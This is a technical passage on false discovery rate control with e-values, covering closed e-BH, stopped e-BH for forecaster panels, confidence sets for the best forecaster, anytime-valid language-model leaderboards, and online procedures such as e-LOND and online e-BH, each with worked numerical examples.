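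Closed e-BH usually accepts several sets. The analyst may choose among them after seeing the data, because the guarantee covers the largest FDP among all the accepted sets. In the example, the analyst could report only the hypotheses with e-values of 55 and 40, perhaps because those forecasters are cheaper to hire. But the hypothesis with an e-value of 20 is acceptable only together with the other three. Accepting it alone would require an average e-value of at least 10 in every subset that contains it, and the lowest average is 3.3. A claim about that forecaster alone therefore has no FDR guarantee, even though the set of four is accepted.

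Xu and colleagues prove that every procedure with FDR at most α has this form for some choice of evidence against each subset. The evidence against A can be defined as 1/α times the FDP that the procedure's rejections would have if A were the set of true nulls. For the actual set of true nulls, its expected value is FDR/α, which is at most 1, and the procedure's own rejections pass the check by construction. Improving an existing procedure therefore requires stronger evidence against the subsets.

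They made a closed version of the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure and compared it with the original on six data sets of p-values. At the 5% level, the number of discoveries stayed at 3 in the smallest data set and rose by 5% to 33% in the others, for example from 129 to 145 among 4,289 hypotheses. These were not forecast comparisons, but the closed version can never reject fewer hypotheses than the original.

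Goeman (2026) extended the approach to the original Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*. The resulting closed BH procedure is valid under the usual positive-dependence condition.

### Can another procedure do better?

In *Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values*, Sun and Wang (2026) proved that closed e-BH is admissible, meaning that no other procedure with the same FDR limit always does as well and sometimes better. The result holds at every FDR level α when closed e-BH returns all its accepted sets. If it returns a single set, the proof requires α below 1/2, which covers any level an analyst would use.

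The example shows why there is no room for improvement. Suppose a new rule accepts everything that closed e-BH accepts and, on the ten e-values above, also accepts the top five hypotheses. Let the fifth be the only true null, and consider the following distribution, where p is a small probability:

- With probability p, the ten e-values are those above. The new rule accepts the top five, one of which is a true null, so the FDP is 0.2.
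- With probability 0.1 × (1 − 0.5p), the fifth e-value is 10 and the others are enormous. Closed e-BH then accepts the fifth hypothesis on its own, for an FDP of 1, and so does the new rule.
- Otherwise, all e-values are zero.

The fifth e-value has an expected value of 0.5p + (1 − 0.5p) = 1, so it is valid. But the expected value of the largest FDP is at least 0.2p + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5p) = 0.1 + 0.15p, which is above the limit of 0.1.

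Sun and Wang's result also covers weighted averages, which let an analyst give more weight to forecasters who looked promising in earlier data. Any weights that add up to 1 within each subset give an admissible procedure, if it reports all accepted sets. But unequal weights can miss discoveries that e-BH would make. The procedure is sure to accept everything e-BH accepts only if each weight is at least 1/K in every subset. With K = 10 hypotheses, the weights in the full set must then be equal, but in a subset of five the minimum weights add up to only half the total, and the analyst can divide the rest freely.

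Conversely, every procedure that controls the FDR for arbitrary e-values is no better than some weighted version of closed e-BH, possibly with a constant added to the average. Among procedures that treat all hypotheses alike, the version with plain averages accepts every set that any other accepts, if α is small enough. These results assume the analyst knows only the e-values and nothing about their dependence. If the e-values are independent, or if the analyst has the p-values, a better procedure may exist.

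### Choosing the level after seeing the data

An analyst who planned for α = 0.05 would reject nothing in the example, even with closed e-BH. *Tuning the false discovery rate in the closed eBH procedure* (Vovk, 2026) shows how to choose the level after seeing the e-values. For each possible set of rejections, the analyst computes the smallest α at which closed e-BH would allow it. An algorithm finds the lowest level for each set size in time that grows with the square of the number of hypotheses. The table gives these levels for the ten forecasters, along with the levels at which e-BH's requirement would allow the same sets.

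| Hypotheses rejected | Lowest level, closed e-BH | Lowest level, e-BH |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 40% | None |

Rejecting three hypotheses is possible at a lower false discovery rate level than rejecting one, because one mistake among three rejections is only a third of them. Most analysts would choose either three rejections at 5.4% or four at 7.6%. They may choose after seeing the whole table, without fixing a selection rule in advance.

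The guarantee, however, becomes a limit of 1 on the expected ratio of the FDP to the reported level, much as in Koning's result for a single test. The average FDP can still exceed the average reported level, so the average level across many reports does not limit the share of false discoveries. In Vovk's example there are two hypotheses, and only the first is true. Its e-value is 2 or 0 with equal probability, and the other e-value is always 100. A researcher reports the largest set whose level is at most 25%. Half the time, this set contains both hypotheses and has a level of 25% and an FDP of 50%. Otherwise, it contains only the second hypothesis and has a level of 2% and an FDP of zero. The FDP averages 25% and the reported level only 13.5%, although the average ratio is exactly 1.

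With a level fixed beforehand, the average FDP over many studies does settle at or below that level. Vovk proves that if every study uses closed e-BH at level α, and its e-values are valid given the results of earlier studies, then the chance that the average FDP over N studies reaches α + ε is at most

exp(−Nε²/(2α + 2ε/3)).

For 400 tournaments at the 10% level, the chance of an average false discovery proportion (FDP) of 15% or more is at most 1.4%. For 100 tournaments, the bound is 34%, so an organiser who runs a few tournaments a year could see an average well above 10% for a long time.

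## Monitoring a fixed panel of forecasters together

The e-BH procedure takes one e-value per forecaster, but during a tournament the evidence changes with every question. An organiser who compares ten forecasters with a benchmark can update ten e-processes each day, apply e-BH to the latest values, and close the tournament as soon as e-BH rejects, say, three null hypotheses. The closing date then depends on all ten forecasters' records, so each e-process has to stay valid when the stopping time also depends on the other nine records.

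### Stopping on the whole panel's results

Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) study this use of e-BH in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*. They distinguish a forecaster's own information set, which contains only the data for comparing that forecaster with the benchmark, from the shared information set, which combines the data for the whole panel. If every e-process is valid in the shared information set, then the value of each one on the closing day is an e-value. The usual proof of e-BH then applies, so the FDR on that day is at most α, regardless of how the forecasters' results depend on one another.

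Analysts often build each e-process from one forecaster's record and check only that the bets are fair given that record. This isn't enough if another forecaster's record contains information about the next bet. Wang and colleagues give an example with coin tosses, restated here for two forecasters, A and B. Each bet multiplies a forecaster's capital by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, so both nulls are true. A's results are the same as B's but reach the organiser a day later, so after day 1 the organiser can read A's day-2 result from B's record. The organiser could then stop at once if that result is a loss and otherwise wait for day 2.

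| A's factor on day 1 | A's factor on day 2 | Organiser stops after | A's capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Day 2 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | Day 1 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | Day 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Day 1 | 0.50 |

The four cases are equally likely, so A's capital averages 1.25 when the organiser stops. A's capital is an e-process in A's own information set but not in the shared one.

Wang and colleagues give a causal condition that rules this out. Given the current round's conditions, such as the day's forecasts and weather charts, its results must not depend on anything from earlier rounds in any forecaster's record. Results within a round may depend on one another in any way, and the organiser may see the next round's conditions before deciding whether to stop. In the example, the condition fails because A's result on day 2 depends on B's result on day 1. If the forecasters' records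 are completely independent, each e-process is valid in the shared information set without this condition, but such independence is rare when forecasters answer the same questions.

The condition is stricter than necessary for comparing scores. For example, it fails when wet days come in spells, unless the day's conditions include the recent weather. The proof requires only that each factor has an expected value of at most 1 given the shared past and the current conditions. An analyst can build this requirement into the null by defining δ_t as the expected score difference given everything that anyone on the panel knew before the outcome. The e-processes for the strong and weak nulls are then valid in the shared information set, as long as every result arrives before the next bet.

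This definition can change whether the null is true. Suppose p is no better than the benchmark given only their two forecasts, but a third forecaster's predictions indicate on which days p will do better. The strong null is then true given the two forecasts but false given the panel's shared information. Rejecting it shows that p was sometimes better given what the whole panel knew, a weaker claim than most readers would expect.

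If each e-process is valid only in its own information set, the FDR can exceed its target, but only by a bounded factor. One divided by each stopped e-process is still a valid p-value, so e-BH becomes the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with dependent p-values. For ten forecasters, the FDR is then at most 2.9 times the target, or about 15% when the target is 5%.

### Adjusters and their price

By Ville's inequality, an e-process reaches a peak of x with probability at most 1/x under the null, whatever else the organiser knows when deciding to stop. Choe and Ramdas use this fact to make an e-process valid in any larger information set. They take its highest value so far and shrink it with an adjuster, an increasing function A that satisfies

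∫ A(x)/x² dx ≤ 1, with the integral running from 1 to infinity.

In the worst case, the peak has probability density 1/x², so the integral is the largest possible expected value of A(peak). Choe and Ramdas's default adjuster is (x − 1 − log x)/(log x)², which appeared earlier for lagged forecasts. In their simulated test of randomness, it lowered the average at the stopping time from 1.39 to 0.60.

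In another simulation, the frequency of an event dropped for 100 steps and then returned to normal. The unadjusted process rose to about 10,000, while an average of the adjusted process and a second e-process reached only about 100. But the unadjusted process later fell below the average, which retained the evidence accumulated by the peak.

With ten forecasters and α = 0.05, e-BH requires an e-value of 200 to reject a single null. With the default adjuster, the peak must reach about 19,500. In the earlier example with a Brier advantage of 0.017, the adjuster raises the typical number of questions from 830 to about 1,540.

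An analyst who wants only a list of rejections can use a smaller correction by applying e-BH to the unadjusted peaks at level α/2.9. This is the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which works in any information set because it treats the peaks as p-values. A single rejection then needs a peak of 586, which takes about 990 questions to reach. Adjusted values are more useful if the analyst wants to average them with other evidence later.

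### Rejections that disappear

e-BH can withdraw a rejection as more data arrive, even in the shared information set. With two forecasters and α = 0.05, it rejects both nulls if both e-values are at least 20, and only one null if its e-value is at least 40 and the other is below 20.

| Day | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 25 | 22 | Both |
| Tuesday | 35 | 18 | Neither |

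A dropped off the list on Tuesday, even though the evidence for A grew, because the evidence for B fell. An organiser who stopped on Monday could report both forecasters, but one who continued to Tuesday cannot go back to Monday's list and keep the same guarantee. Choosing Monday after seeing Tuesday's data is not a valid stopping time, because the decision to stop can depend only on the data available at that point.

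The FDR at a stopping time is the expected FDP on the day the organiser stops. The SupFDR is the expected value of the largest FDP over all days, so it covers a reader who looks back and picks out the worst list. If every null is true, the two can be equal, because any rejection makes the FDP 1 and the organiser can stop on the day of the first rejection. If some nulls are false, the day with the largest FDP may be identifiable only afterwards, and the SupFDR can exceed α even when the FDR at every stopping time is at most α.

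We can bound the excess with the proof of e-BH. On every day, the FDP is at most α times the sum of the true nulls' e-processes divided by K. That sum divided by K is itself an e-process, so by Ville's inequality, the chance that the FDP ever reaches u is at most α/u. Averaging over u between 0 and 1 gives

SupFDR ≤ α × (1 + log(1/α)).

For α = 0.05 this is 20%, however many forecasters there are. Running e-BH at 0.87% instead brings the bound down to 5%.

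Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, argue that an analyst should never lose a discovery by collecting more data. Suppose the e-values for A and B are 30 and 15 on Monday and 15 and 30 on Tuesday. e-BH rejects nothing on either day. If the analyst had stopped collecting data on A after Monday, both e-values would have been 30 on Tuesday, and e-BH would have rejected both nulls because each e-value was at least 20. To prevent this, Tavyrikov and colleagues recommend using each e-process's highest value so far, so that the list of rejections never shrinks.

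But e-BH with unadjusted peaks can exceed the FDR limit, as they show in an example with two true nulls and α = 0.05. With probability 10%, both e-processes start at 10; otherwise, both start at zero. In each later round, three outcomes are equally likely: both e-processes halve, A's doubles while B's halves, or B's doubles while A's halves. Each e-process is a fair bet, but in a million simulated runs the FDR was about 1.08α, or 5.4%. With two hypotheses, the excess can never be more than half of α. Closed e-BH has the same problem, since it rejects everything that e-BH rejects. If the e-processes are independent, e-BH with unadjusted peaks keeps the FDR at or below α.

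Tavyrikov and colleagues prove that e-BH with adjusted peaks controls the FDR under any dependence. Their criterion, FDR-sup, applies to the list based on the final peaks. The SupFDR is also at most α, because adjusted peaks never fall, so their final values bound the FDP on every earlier day. In a simulation with 200 correlated hypotheses and 2,000 observations of each, adjustment noticeably reduced power, which they call an important drawback. The FDR stayed below α in that simulation even with unadjusted peaks, so the adjustment was not needed there.

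An organiser can also prevent withdrawn rejections by no longer betting on a forecaster once e-BH has rejected its null. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* for experiments where the experimenter chooses which hypothesis to sample next. If e-BH has rejected R hypotheses, each has an e-value of at least K/(αR). As long as these R e-values stay fixed, they continue to meet the threshold however the others change. In the first example, A and B would therefore stay on the list after Monday. Stopping the bets doesn't help in the second example, because e-BH never rejected anything there. The FDR guarantee also still covers only one stopping time.

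The next table compares four rules for ten forecasters at α = 0.05. Bonferroni's rule rejects a null once its e-process reaches K/α. The middle columns give the e-value or peak required for each rejection.

| Rule | One rejection | Five rejections | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-BH, current values | 200 | 40 | FDR at one stopping time, if valid in the shared information set |
| e-BH, peaks, level α/2.9 | 586 | 117 | SupFDR, any information sets |
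| e-BH, adjusted peaks | 19,500 | 2,450 | SupFDR, any information sets |
| Bonferroni, peaks | 200 | 200 | At most a 5% chance of any false rejection, ever |

### Keeping a set that contains the best forecasters

When a panel has no natural benchmark, an organiser may want to drop weak forecasters over time without dropping the best one. Arnold and colleagues construct sequential model confidence sets for this purpose. With probability at least 1 − α, the set contains every best forecaster at all times. It can start with the whole panel and shrink as evidence accumulates, so its size shows how much uncertainty remains.

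The construction has three steps:

1. For every ordered pair i and j, run an e-process against the null that i is at least as good as j.
2. For each forecaster i, average these e-processes over all rivals. This gives an e-process against the null that i is at least as good as everyone else.
3. Correct for testing several forecasters. For each i, look at every group of forecasters that includes i and take the lowest average e-value of any such group. Exclude i if this lowest average is at least 1/α.

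Suppose four forecasters have averages of 60, 25, 3 and 0.5 after the second step, and α = 0.1, so the threshold is 10. For the forecaster with 60, the lowest group average is (60 + 3 + 0.5)/3 = 21.2, so the organiser excludes that forecaster. For the forecaster with 25, the lowest is (25 + 3 + 0.5)/3 = 9.5, so that forecaster stays, even though 25 alone exceeds the threshold.

Arnold and colleagues tested the method on 49 simulated forecasters with different errors in the mean and spread, only one of which was ideal. After 1,000 observations, the 90% set contained 8.4 forecasters on average, and it never excluded the ideal one in 1,000 runs. The fixed-sample method that inspired this work usually gave smaller sets, but when Arnold and colleagues applied it repeatedly, its coverage fell to about 80%. The sequential method's 100% coverage suggests that it is stricter than necessary.

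They also applied it to six models that forecast weekly US deaths from Covid-19 from 2020 to 2024. Two ensembles, which combined other models' forecasts, stayed in the 90% set throughout for all four forecast quantiles shown. An epidemiological model called PSI-draft dropped out earlier than a naive baseline built around the latest weekly figure, which is a strong reason not to rely on it. The method could not separate the two ensembles, although one was designed to improve on the other by using only the ten best recent models.

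This application tested strong nulls, so excluding a model shows only that some rival was better in at least one week. If no model is best every week, there is no best model to keep, so the guarantee covers nothing. The ensembles had access to the other models' forecasts, so it is plausible, but not certain, that an ensemble was best every week.

### Leaderboards for language models

Organisers of language-model leaderboards often check the standings during an evaluation and stop when the order looks clear. Two papers from September 2026 give rankings that stay valid under this monitoring, but they account for different sources of randomness.

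*Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) treats the order of the questions as random. For every pair of models, an e-process measures the evidence that one scores higher than the other on the full benchmark. All models answer the same questions in the same order, so the e-processes share an information set. The method starts with every possible ordering of the models, including ties, and discards those that the data contradict. For example, if the true order were A, B, C, the e-processes for "B beats A", "C beats A" and "C beats B" should all stay small. If they reach 70, 0.5 and 0.5, their average is 23.7, which is above 20, so the method discards that order at the 5% level. It reports that A beats B only if every remaining order places A above B.

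The bets also use the benchmark's finite size. If A leads B by 30 correct answers with 100 questions left, B can catch up only by outscoring A by an average of 0.3 per question. Even a tie on the next question is evidence that A will finish ahead, so a clear lead produces stronger evidence as fewer questions remain.

Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally good models and checked the ranking 200 times over 2,000 questions. Fixed-sample methods made at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test, while the new method did so in 1.6%. With a single planned check, the fixed-sample methods had error rates of 3.3% and 3.6%, so the repeated checks caused the excess errors.

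They then used published results for 395 models from a January 2024 snapshot of the Open LLM Leaderboard. On the knowledge benchmark MMLU, the method identified the top three models using 6.2% of the full evaluation. It needed so little because it stopped evaluating each model once that model's status was clear, and most models were far from the top three. With only the 20 best models, it needed 31%. Halfway through the benchmark, the method had established 86% of the true pairwise differences among all 395 models, but only 50% among the top 20. On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, it had established almost none among the top 20.

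A model may answer the same question differently each time. To account for this, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, run the entire benchmark repeatedly and compare the models' expected scores across runs. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the ranking from a single run differed from the ranking over 20 runs in 9 of 20 cases. Khosravi and Huo's method, applied to the recorded answers from one run, would count that run's chance variation as part of each model's ability.

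The null hypothesis here limits only A's average advantage over the whole benchmark, so A may be stronger on some questions even when the null is true. A bet that favoured those questions could then grow even if A were no better overall, just as bets placed only on Sundays cannot test the weak null. Gao and colleagues therefore divide the benchmark into blocks, such as separate conversations, and bet on each block in proportion to its size. Answers within a block may depend on one another, but different blocks and different runs must be independent, an assumption that a shared cache, for example, could violate.

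Gao and colleagues compared ten open models on four benchmarks. On GSM8K, their method established which model was better in 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs, while the fastest competing method with the same guarantee needed six. Some of these differences are small. Granite-4.1-8B led Phi-4 by only 0.7 percentage points, and the method could no longer establish that lead when they required it to exceed one point. The results apply only to the questions on these benchmarks, not to new ones.

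Both designs give every active model the same questions. In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) instead choose which two models to compare next and which prompt to give them. Human judges pick the better answer. A sorting algorithm selects the pairs, and a language model predicts which prompts are likely to reveal a difference between the two models. To keep the bet fair, the method multiplies each factor by the prompt's target probability divided by its probability of being chosen. If the method chooses a prompt with twice its target probability, it halves the factor. The method produced accurate rankings with about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget.

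### When to limit the chance of any error

Sequential model confidence sets and the leaderboards of Khosravi and Huo and of Gao and colleagues control the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false rejection. This is the better target when a single error can spoil the result. Suppose an organiser drops 20 of 30 forecasters and one of the 20 is the best on the panel. The FDP is only 5%, but the remaining set no longer contains the best forecaster, which it was meant to include. Arnold and colleagues note that a version based on the FDR is possible, but it would limit only the share of wrong exclusions.

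Family-wise control also suits leaderboards because readers quote individual comparisons. If the whole list of claims has at most a 5% chance of containing an error, so does any part of it that a reader selects. An FDR of 5% doesn't guarantee this, since a reader might select only the false claims.

For small panels, family-wise control may lose no power compared with false discovery rate control. With ten forecasters, e-BH on peaks at the level α/2.9 has a lower threshold than Bonferroni's rule only if it rejects at least three nulls. With 200 forecasters, the divisor is 5.9 and e-BH must reject at least six. Bonferroni's rule works with peaks and needs no shared information set, so an organiser who expects only one or two discoveries has little reason to choose the corrected e-BH.

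FDR control is more useful for screening many forecasters, when a false discovery leads only to a further trial. An organiser with 200 entrants could use e-BH to choose 20 for a final round, then start new e-processes on fresh questions and apply family-wise control before declaring any of them better than the benchmark.

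## Testing a stream of forecasters or signals that keeps growing

A forecasting platform may admit new entrants every week, and an investment fund may keep testing trading signals as its software generates them. The analyst does not know in advance how many null hypotheses will arrive, and usually has to decide on each one as it arrives. Statisticians call this online multiple testing.

The e-BH procedure controls the false discovery rate for a panel of K forecasters, but its thresholds, K/(αk), depend on K. An analyst could rerun it after each arrival, with K equal to the number of forecasters so far. Suppose the first three forecasters have e-values of 16, 1 and 40, and α = 0.1.

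| Forecasters so far | E-values | Needed for rejection | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 10 | First |
| 2 | 16, 1 | 20 for one, 10 each for two | None |
| 3 | 16, 1, 40 | 30 for one, 15 each for two | First and third |

The platform would announce that the first forecaster beats the benchmark, retract the claim, and then announce it again, even though that forecaster's e-value never changed.

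The error guarantee also fails if the analyst can choose when to stop. Suppose e-BH is run with a target FDR of 10% and every null is true. Forecaster number t has an e-value of 10t with probability 1/(10t) and zero otherwise, which gives an expected value of 1. Suppose also that at most one of the first ten forecasters has a nonzero e-value. e-BH rejects that forecaster's null as soon as the e-value arrives, so the chance of a false discovery among the first ten is 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or 29%. An analyst who stops at the first discovery, or after ten forecasters if there is none, therefore has an FDR of 29%.

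### Alpha-investing and e-LOND

Foster and Stine posed the problem in 2008, while looking for a fast way to select variables from a long stream of candidates. In their method, alpha-investing, the analyst starts with a budget of error probability, spends part of it on each test and earns some back with each discovery. Later methods refined this idea, but most need p-values that are independent or positively dependent. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (Xu and Ramdas, 2023) introduced e-LOND, which uses e-values and allows any dependence among them.

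Before the stream starts, the analyst chooses nonnegative weights γ_1, γ_2, … that add up to at most 1. If the analyst has made R discoveries before test t, the level of that test is αγ_t(R + 1), and the analyst rejects the null if

e_t ≥ 1/(αγ_t(R + 1)).

Without the factor R + 1, this would be a weighted Bonferroni rule. The factor makes later hypotheses easier to reject after each discovery, because one false discovery is a smaller share of a longer list of discoveries.

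To prove the guarantee, consider a true null i that the analyst rejected after R_i earlier discoveries. At any later time the list contains at least R_i + 1 discoveries, so this mistake adds at most 1/(R_i + 1) to the FDP. By the rejection rule, 1/(R_i + 1) is at most αγ_i e_i. Adding up these bounds, and then including the true nulls that the analyst did not reject, gives

FDP ≤ α × (sum of γ_i e_i over all true nulls in the stream).

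Each e-value on the right has an expected value of at most 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, so the FDR is at most α. The right side doesn't change over time, so it also bounds the largest FDP the list ever reaches, which means the SupFDR is at most α. An analyst can therefore stop the stream at the hundredth discovery, or when the list looks strongest, and the FDR will still be at most α. Xu and Ramdas stated their result for fixed times, and *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (Fischer, Xu and Ramdas, 2026) extended it to the SupFDR.

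This is the averaging argument behind e-BH, but with unequal weights instead of a weight of 1/K for each of the K hypotheses. In the monitored panel, the SupFDR could exceed α because the e-values kept changing after each list, whereas here each e-value is final when the analyst uses it. The bound cannot be lowered in general, because Xu and Ramdas construct e-values for which the FDR of e-LOND is arbitrarily close to α.

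### How the weights affect late arrivals

A common choice is γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), whose values 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1. At α = 0.1, the threshold for test t is then 10t(t + 1)/(R + 1). The first forecaster needs an e-value of 20. The second needs 60, or 30 if the first was a discovery. The tenth needs 1,100, or 275 after three discoveries.

A forecaster with the Brier advantage of 0.017 from the earlier planning example needs about 470 questions to reach a threshold of 20, about 870 to reach 275 and about 1,090 to reach 1,100. If there have been no discoveries, the hundredth forecaster needs an e-value of 101,000, which takes about 1,790 questions. The platform can make up for the higher thresholds that later forecasters face by asking more questions, but a trading signal tested on a fixed stretch of price history may have no chance of reaching a threshold that high.

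The analyst can spread the weights more evenly, which gives later tests more power and earlier tests less. With geometric weights, each test receives a fixed share of the remaining weight. The table gives thresholds at α = 0.1 before any discovery.

| Test | 1/(t(t + 1)) | Geometric, 1% share | Geometric, 0.1% share | Equal over 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
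| 10 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 10,100 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 101,000 | 2,700 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 23 million | 27,000 | No test possible |

A 1% share suits a platform that expects about a hundred entrants, while 1/(t(t + 1)) suits an analyst who has put the most promising candidates first. Fischer and colleagues simulated two p-value procedures on 1,000 hypotheses and found that the procedure with more power at a 1% share had less power at 0.1%, so the choice of weights can matter as much as the choice of procedure.

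No choice of weights keeps the thresholds low forever. If the weights never increase, then t × γ_t must shrink to zero, because otherwise the weights would add up to infinity. The level of test t is at most α × t × γ_t, even if every earlier test produced a discovery, so it also shrinks to zero.

Allowing for any dependence between tests requires a larger correction with p-values than with e-values. The p-value method r-LOND typically divides the level of test t by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t, which is about 7.5 by the thousandth test. Xu and Ramdas simulated 1,000 tests with up to 200 observations each, and e-LOND had more power than r-LOND throughout. They also tried LORD*, which requires knowledge of which tests depend on one another and ignores earlier discoveries from dependent tests. It did better than e-LOND when only a few neighbouring tests were dependent, but worse once the dependence reached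 150 to 250 tests back, depending on signal strength.

### Rejecting an earlier hypothesis later

A platform can add a forecaster to its list of skilled forecasters later without contradicting itself, because leaving the forecaster off the list did not amount to claiming that the forecaster was unskilled. Removing a name, however, could do harm. Fischer and colleagues use this asymmetry in online e-BH, which can turn an earlier non-rejection into a rejection but never the reverse.

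After each arrival, the analyst finds the largest k such that at least k of the hypotheses so far satisfy e_i ≥ 1/(αγ_i k), and rejects all hypotheses that meet this condition. New arrivals can never decrease k, so every earlier rejection stands. If the analyst gives each of K hypotheses the weight γ_i = 1/K, the result after the last arrival is the same as ordinary e-BH.

Suppose three forecasters arrive with e-values of 15, 70 and 45, with α = 0.1 and weights 1/(t(t + 1)).

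| Forecaster | E-value | e-LOND threshold | e-LOND | Online e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 20 | Not rejected | Rejected when forecaster 2 arrives |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 3 | 45 | 60 | Not rejected | Rejected |

When the second forecaster arrives, rejecting both nulls requires e-values of at least 10 and 30, so the first null can now be rejected. After two discoveries, the third requires an e-value of only 40. Online e-BH can make discoveries even when no hypothesis could pass alone. For example, with e-values of 15 and 35, it rejects both nulls, while e-LOND rejects neither.

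Every hypothesis that online e-BH rejects satisfies the inequality used in the e-LOND proof, with the current number of discoveries in place of R_i + 1. Its SupFDR is therefore at most α under any dependence, and it always rejects at least what e-LOND rejects. In simulations with 1,000 hypotheses and correlated batches of 20, Fischer and colleagues found a substantial gain in power when the signals were weak and a slightly smaller one when they were strong. When each decision has its own deadline, their intermediate procedure, e-TOAD, can reject a hypothesis until its deadline passes.

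The matching procedure for p-values, online BH, has a weaker guarantee. If the p-values are positively dependent, its FDR is at most α at any fixed time, but its SupFDR can be as high as α(1 + log(1/α)), which is 33% at α = 0.1. Fischer and colleagues show that for small α, the SupFDR can come close to this bound even when the p-values are independent. Under arbitrary dependence, there is no useful bound for an endless stream.

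Online e-BH can also use boosted e-values. In an example with normal data, the boosting factor was 1.17 under arbitrary dependence. It rose to 1.54 when the e-value was independent of a past period containing ten discoveries, because the analyst then knew that the e-value would never have to meet the strictest thresholds.

### Using the weight of false nulls

The e-LOND proof uses only the weights of the true nulls, so if some nulls are false, part of the total weight of 1 goes unused. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) gives two ways to recover it.

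In donation e-LOND, earlier hypotheses pass evidence to the new one. An unrejected hypothesis i can give up to one unit of its e-value, which counts as γ_i times that amount. A rejected hypothesis can also give up to one unit, but only from the part of its e-value that it no longer needs to stay on the list. If these donations add up to W, the new hypothesis needs an e-value of

[1/(α(R + 1)) − W]/γ_t,

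compared with 1/(αγ_t(R + 1)) in e-LOND.

The limit of one unit keeps the procedure valid. Donations between true nulls cancel out, so the true nulls as a group can gain only from false ones. A false null with weight γ_i gives at most γ_i. After all donations, the expected weighted sum of the true nulls' e-values is therefore at most the sum of all the weights, which is at most 1. The rest of the e-LOND proof is unchanged.

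Closed e-LOND applies the closure principle described earlier for e-BH, but with unequal weights. Within each set of hypotheses that could be the true nulls, the earliest hypothesis gets the weight γ_1, the next gets γ_2, and so on. The new hypothesis joins the list only if, for every set, the share of the list that lies in the set is at most α times the set's weighted sum of e-values. Later hypotheses never change the weights within an existing set, so the set's weighted sum cannot fall, and the guarantee covers the SupFDR. A late hypothesis is easier to reject because false nulls before it no longer use up the largest weights.

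We can compare the resulting thresholds at α = 0.1 with weights 1/(t(t + 1)).

| Earlier e-values | Next test | e-LOND | Donation e-LOND | Closed e-LOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (not rejected) | 2nd | 60 | 57 | 20 |
| 100 (rejected) | 2nd | 30 | 27 | 10 |
| Eleven of 1,000 (all rejected) | 12th | 130 | 0 | 1.7 |

In the second row, the strictest condition for closed e-LOND comes from supposing that only the new null is true. That null would then make up half of a list of two and have weight 1/2, so it needs 1/2 ≤ 0.1 × e/2, or an e-value of at least 10.

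In the last row, donation e-LOND rejects the twelfth null after eleven very strong discoveries, even if the twelfth e-value is zero. Many users will find this strange, but the guarantee still holds because one mistake among twelve discoveries is an FDP of 8.3%. The twelfth forecaster is on the list only because of the others, so being on the list is not a reason to hire that forecaster. An analyst can set a minimum e-value for every rejection without affecting the guarantee, since the list was already valid before the new forecaster joined it.

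Closed e-LOND is much slower than donation e-LOND because its computation per decision grows with the square of the number of hypotheses so far, rather than the logarithm. In Xu and colleagues' timing experiments, with streams of up to 3,000 hypotheses, closed e-LOND took on the order of an hour for the longest streams, while donation e-LOND took milliseconds. The difference hardly matters for a platform with a few hundred forecasters, but it rules out closed e-LOND for a fund that screens tens of thousands of signals.

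Neither closed e-LOND nor donation e-LOND is always better than the other. In simulations with 200 correlated hypotheses, both had more power than e-LOND, and closed e-LOND's lead over donation e-LOND grew with the share of false nulls. But donation e-LOND did better on half-hourly counts of New York taxi passengers, where each null is that demand was normal at that time. It made 16 discoveries during marked events such as holidays and a snowstorm, compared with 10 for closed e-LOND and 8 for e-LOND. These counts suggest more power but do not measure it, because the marked events are an incomplete record of unusual demand.

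Donations can also improve online e-BH. The computation needed for each new hypothesis then grows slightly faster than the number of hypotheses so far, which is still manageable for fairly long streams.

### Letting past results set the weights

E-LOND fixes its weights in advance, so the analyst cannot save budget during a run of poor candidates and use it on better ones. *e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) allows the analyst to do this under a stronger assumption, conditional validity, which means that each true null's e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given all earlier decisions.

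Their main procedure, e-LORD, starts with a budget of α and charges each test its level divided by R + 1, where R is again the number of earlier discoveries. The level of the next test is

ω_t × (remaining budget) × (R + 1),

where the share ω_t can depend on past decisions. Because this level is settled before the e-value arrives, conditional validity ensures that each test adds no more to the expected FDP than its charge. The charges never exceed α in total, so the FDR is at most α. Zhang and colleagues prove this for fixed times, but each charge already uses the number of discoveries at the time of the test, so the same argument also covers the SupFDR.

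Conditional validity often fails for forecasters who answer the same questions. Suppose two entrants submit identical forecasts, and their shared e-value is 20 with probability 1/20 and zero otherwise. If the analyst rejects the first null, the second e-value must be 20, so its expected value given the past is 20 instead of 1. To restore conditional validity, the platform can test each new entrant on questions that resolve after all earlier decisions, with a null that conditions on everything known by then. Trading signals tested on the same price history cannot meet this condition, so e-LOND is safer for them.

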